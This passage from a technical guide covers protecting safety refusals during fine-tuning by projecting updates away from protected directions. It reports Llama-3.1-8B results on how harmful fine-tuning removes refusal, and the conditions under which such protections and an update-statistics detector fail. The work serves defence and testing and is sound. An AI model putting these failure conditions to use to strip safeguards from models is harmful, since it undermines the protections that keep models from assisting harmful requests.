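If the constrained update has size 4 and the unconstrained one has size 10, scaling the unconstrained update by 0.4 makes their sizes equal. If the scaled update is as safe and accurate as the constrained one, the choice of directions added nothing. A constrained update can also be larger than the unconstrained one, for example when learning the task while avoiding the protected directions takes a larger update. In that case, a smaller size can't explain the constrained update's safety.

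Lee and colleagues compared shrinking with a projection in the style of Safe LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B. The projection left at most 17% of the update's size. The refusal rates after two kinds of ordinary harmful fine-tuning were:

| Repair | All seven modules, five passes | Attention modules, three passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Projection | 88–96% | 80–94% |
| Shrinking to the same size | 48–78% | 28–70% |
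| Random subspace | 2–36% | 2–22% |

Shrinking the update accounts for much of the recovery, and the choice of directions accounts for the rest. A comparison with the random subspace alone would have overstated the importance of the directions, because that subspace kept 42% to 46% of the update's size.

### Rechecking the chosen setting

A setting that passes has passed for one length of training, one set of adapters and one kind of data. Longer training usually makes the update larger, and the leakage bound grows with the square of its size. In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues measured how well deleting the top two directions of a harmful update restored refusal after different numbers of passes:

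| Passes over the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the update | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Refusal after the repair | 85% | 79% | 71% | 41% | 34% |

A test that stopped after three passes would have missed most of the decline. Between the first and eighth passes, the update grew to about 3.5 times its size. For a projector with a fixed k, the same growth would raise the bound on squared leakage about twelvefold. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports its main comparison after 300 training steps but extends some runs to 1,000 to see whether the loss of safety persists. At its standard settings of 1,000 examples and four per step, 300 steps is 1.2 passes and 1,000 steps is four.

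Adding adapters to more modules gives training more ways to change the model, and each new adapter needs its own projector for the guarantee to hold. The share of harmful data also matters. Freezing the lower layers of Llama-3.1-8B preserved most refusals when 5% of the data was harmful, but few when 15% was. To test the protection, the user can vary one condition at a time, then combine the hardest values the model is likely to meet. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting both the range in which the protection works and the point at which it fails.

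Statistics of the update can't replace these tests. Lee and colleagues built a detector that measures how evenly an update spreads over its directions, and set it to flag about 5% of harmless fine-tunes. It flagged only 3 of the 14 harmful fine-tunes where deleting two directions had failed to restore refusal. If customers might deliberately try to remove refusal, the user also needs a test in which the attacker knows how the protection works.

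### What to measure when a setting fails

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|
| High leakage on held-out harmful prompts | Too few or too similar recorded prompts; k too small; a trained module without a projector | Leakage in each layer, on recorded and held-out prompts separately |
| Flat task loss | Too few free dimensions; task inputs mostly inside the protected subspace; learning rate too low | Share of the task inputs' energy that remains after projection, in each module |
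| Safety that decays late in training | A growing update; training that moves into unprotected directions | Leakage divided by the size of the update, after each pass |
| Refusals of harmless requests confined to lookalikes | Mistaken refusals kept from the original model; new ones caused by leakage | Comparison with the original model's reply to each lookalike |

If leakage is high only on held-out prompts, the recording probably misses some kinds of harmful request, and adding those kinds will help more than adding more prompts like those already recorded. If leakage is high on recorded prompts too, k is too small or a projector is missing. The cause must lie in a layer before the first one whose input changes on recorded prompts.

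The constraint is the cause of flat task loss only if an unconstrained run learned the task at the same learning rate. In that case, any module where projection removes almost all of the task inputs' energy needs a smaller k or no projector. If plenty of the energy remains, the task may just need a larger update, so the user can try a higher learning rate or longer training before reducing the protection.

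When safety decays late in fine-tuning, a steady ratio of leakage to update size means the update is just growing, so stopping earlier or limiting its size should help. A rising ratio means more of the update lies in directions that harmful prompts use but the projector doesn't block, so the constraint needs a larger k or a broader recording. If leakage on the prompts stays low while the harmful score rises, the user can add refusals to the recording so that it covers the reply too.

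If the original model already refused the lookalikes, the remedy from the previous section is to correct that model first. If it answered them, the remedy is to add similar lookalikes to the recording. The user can check the result on lookalikes kept out of the recording.
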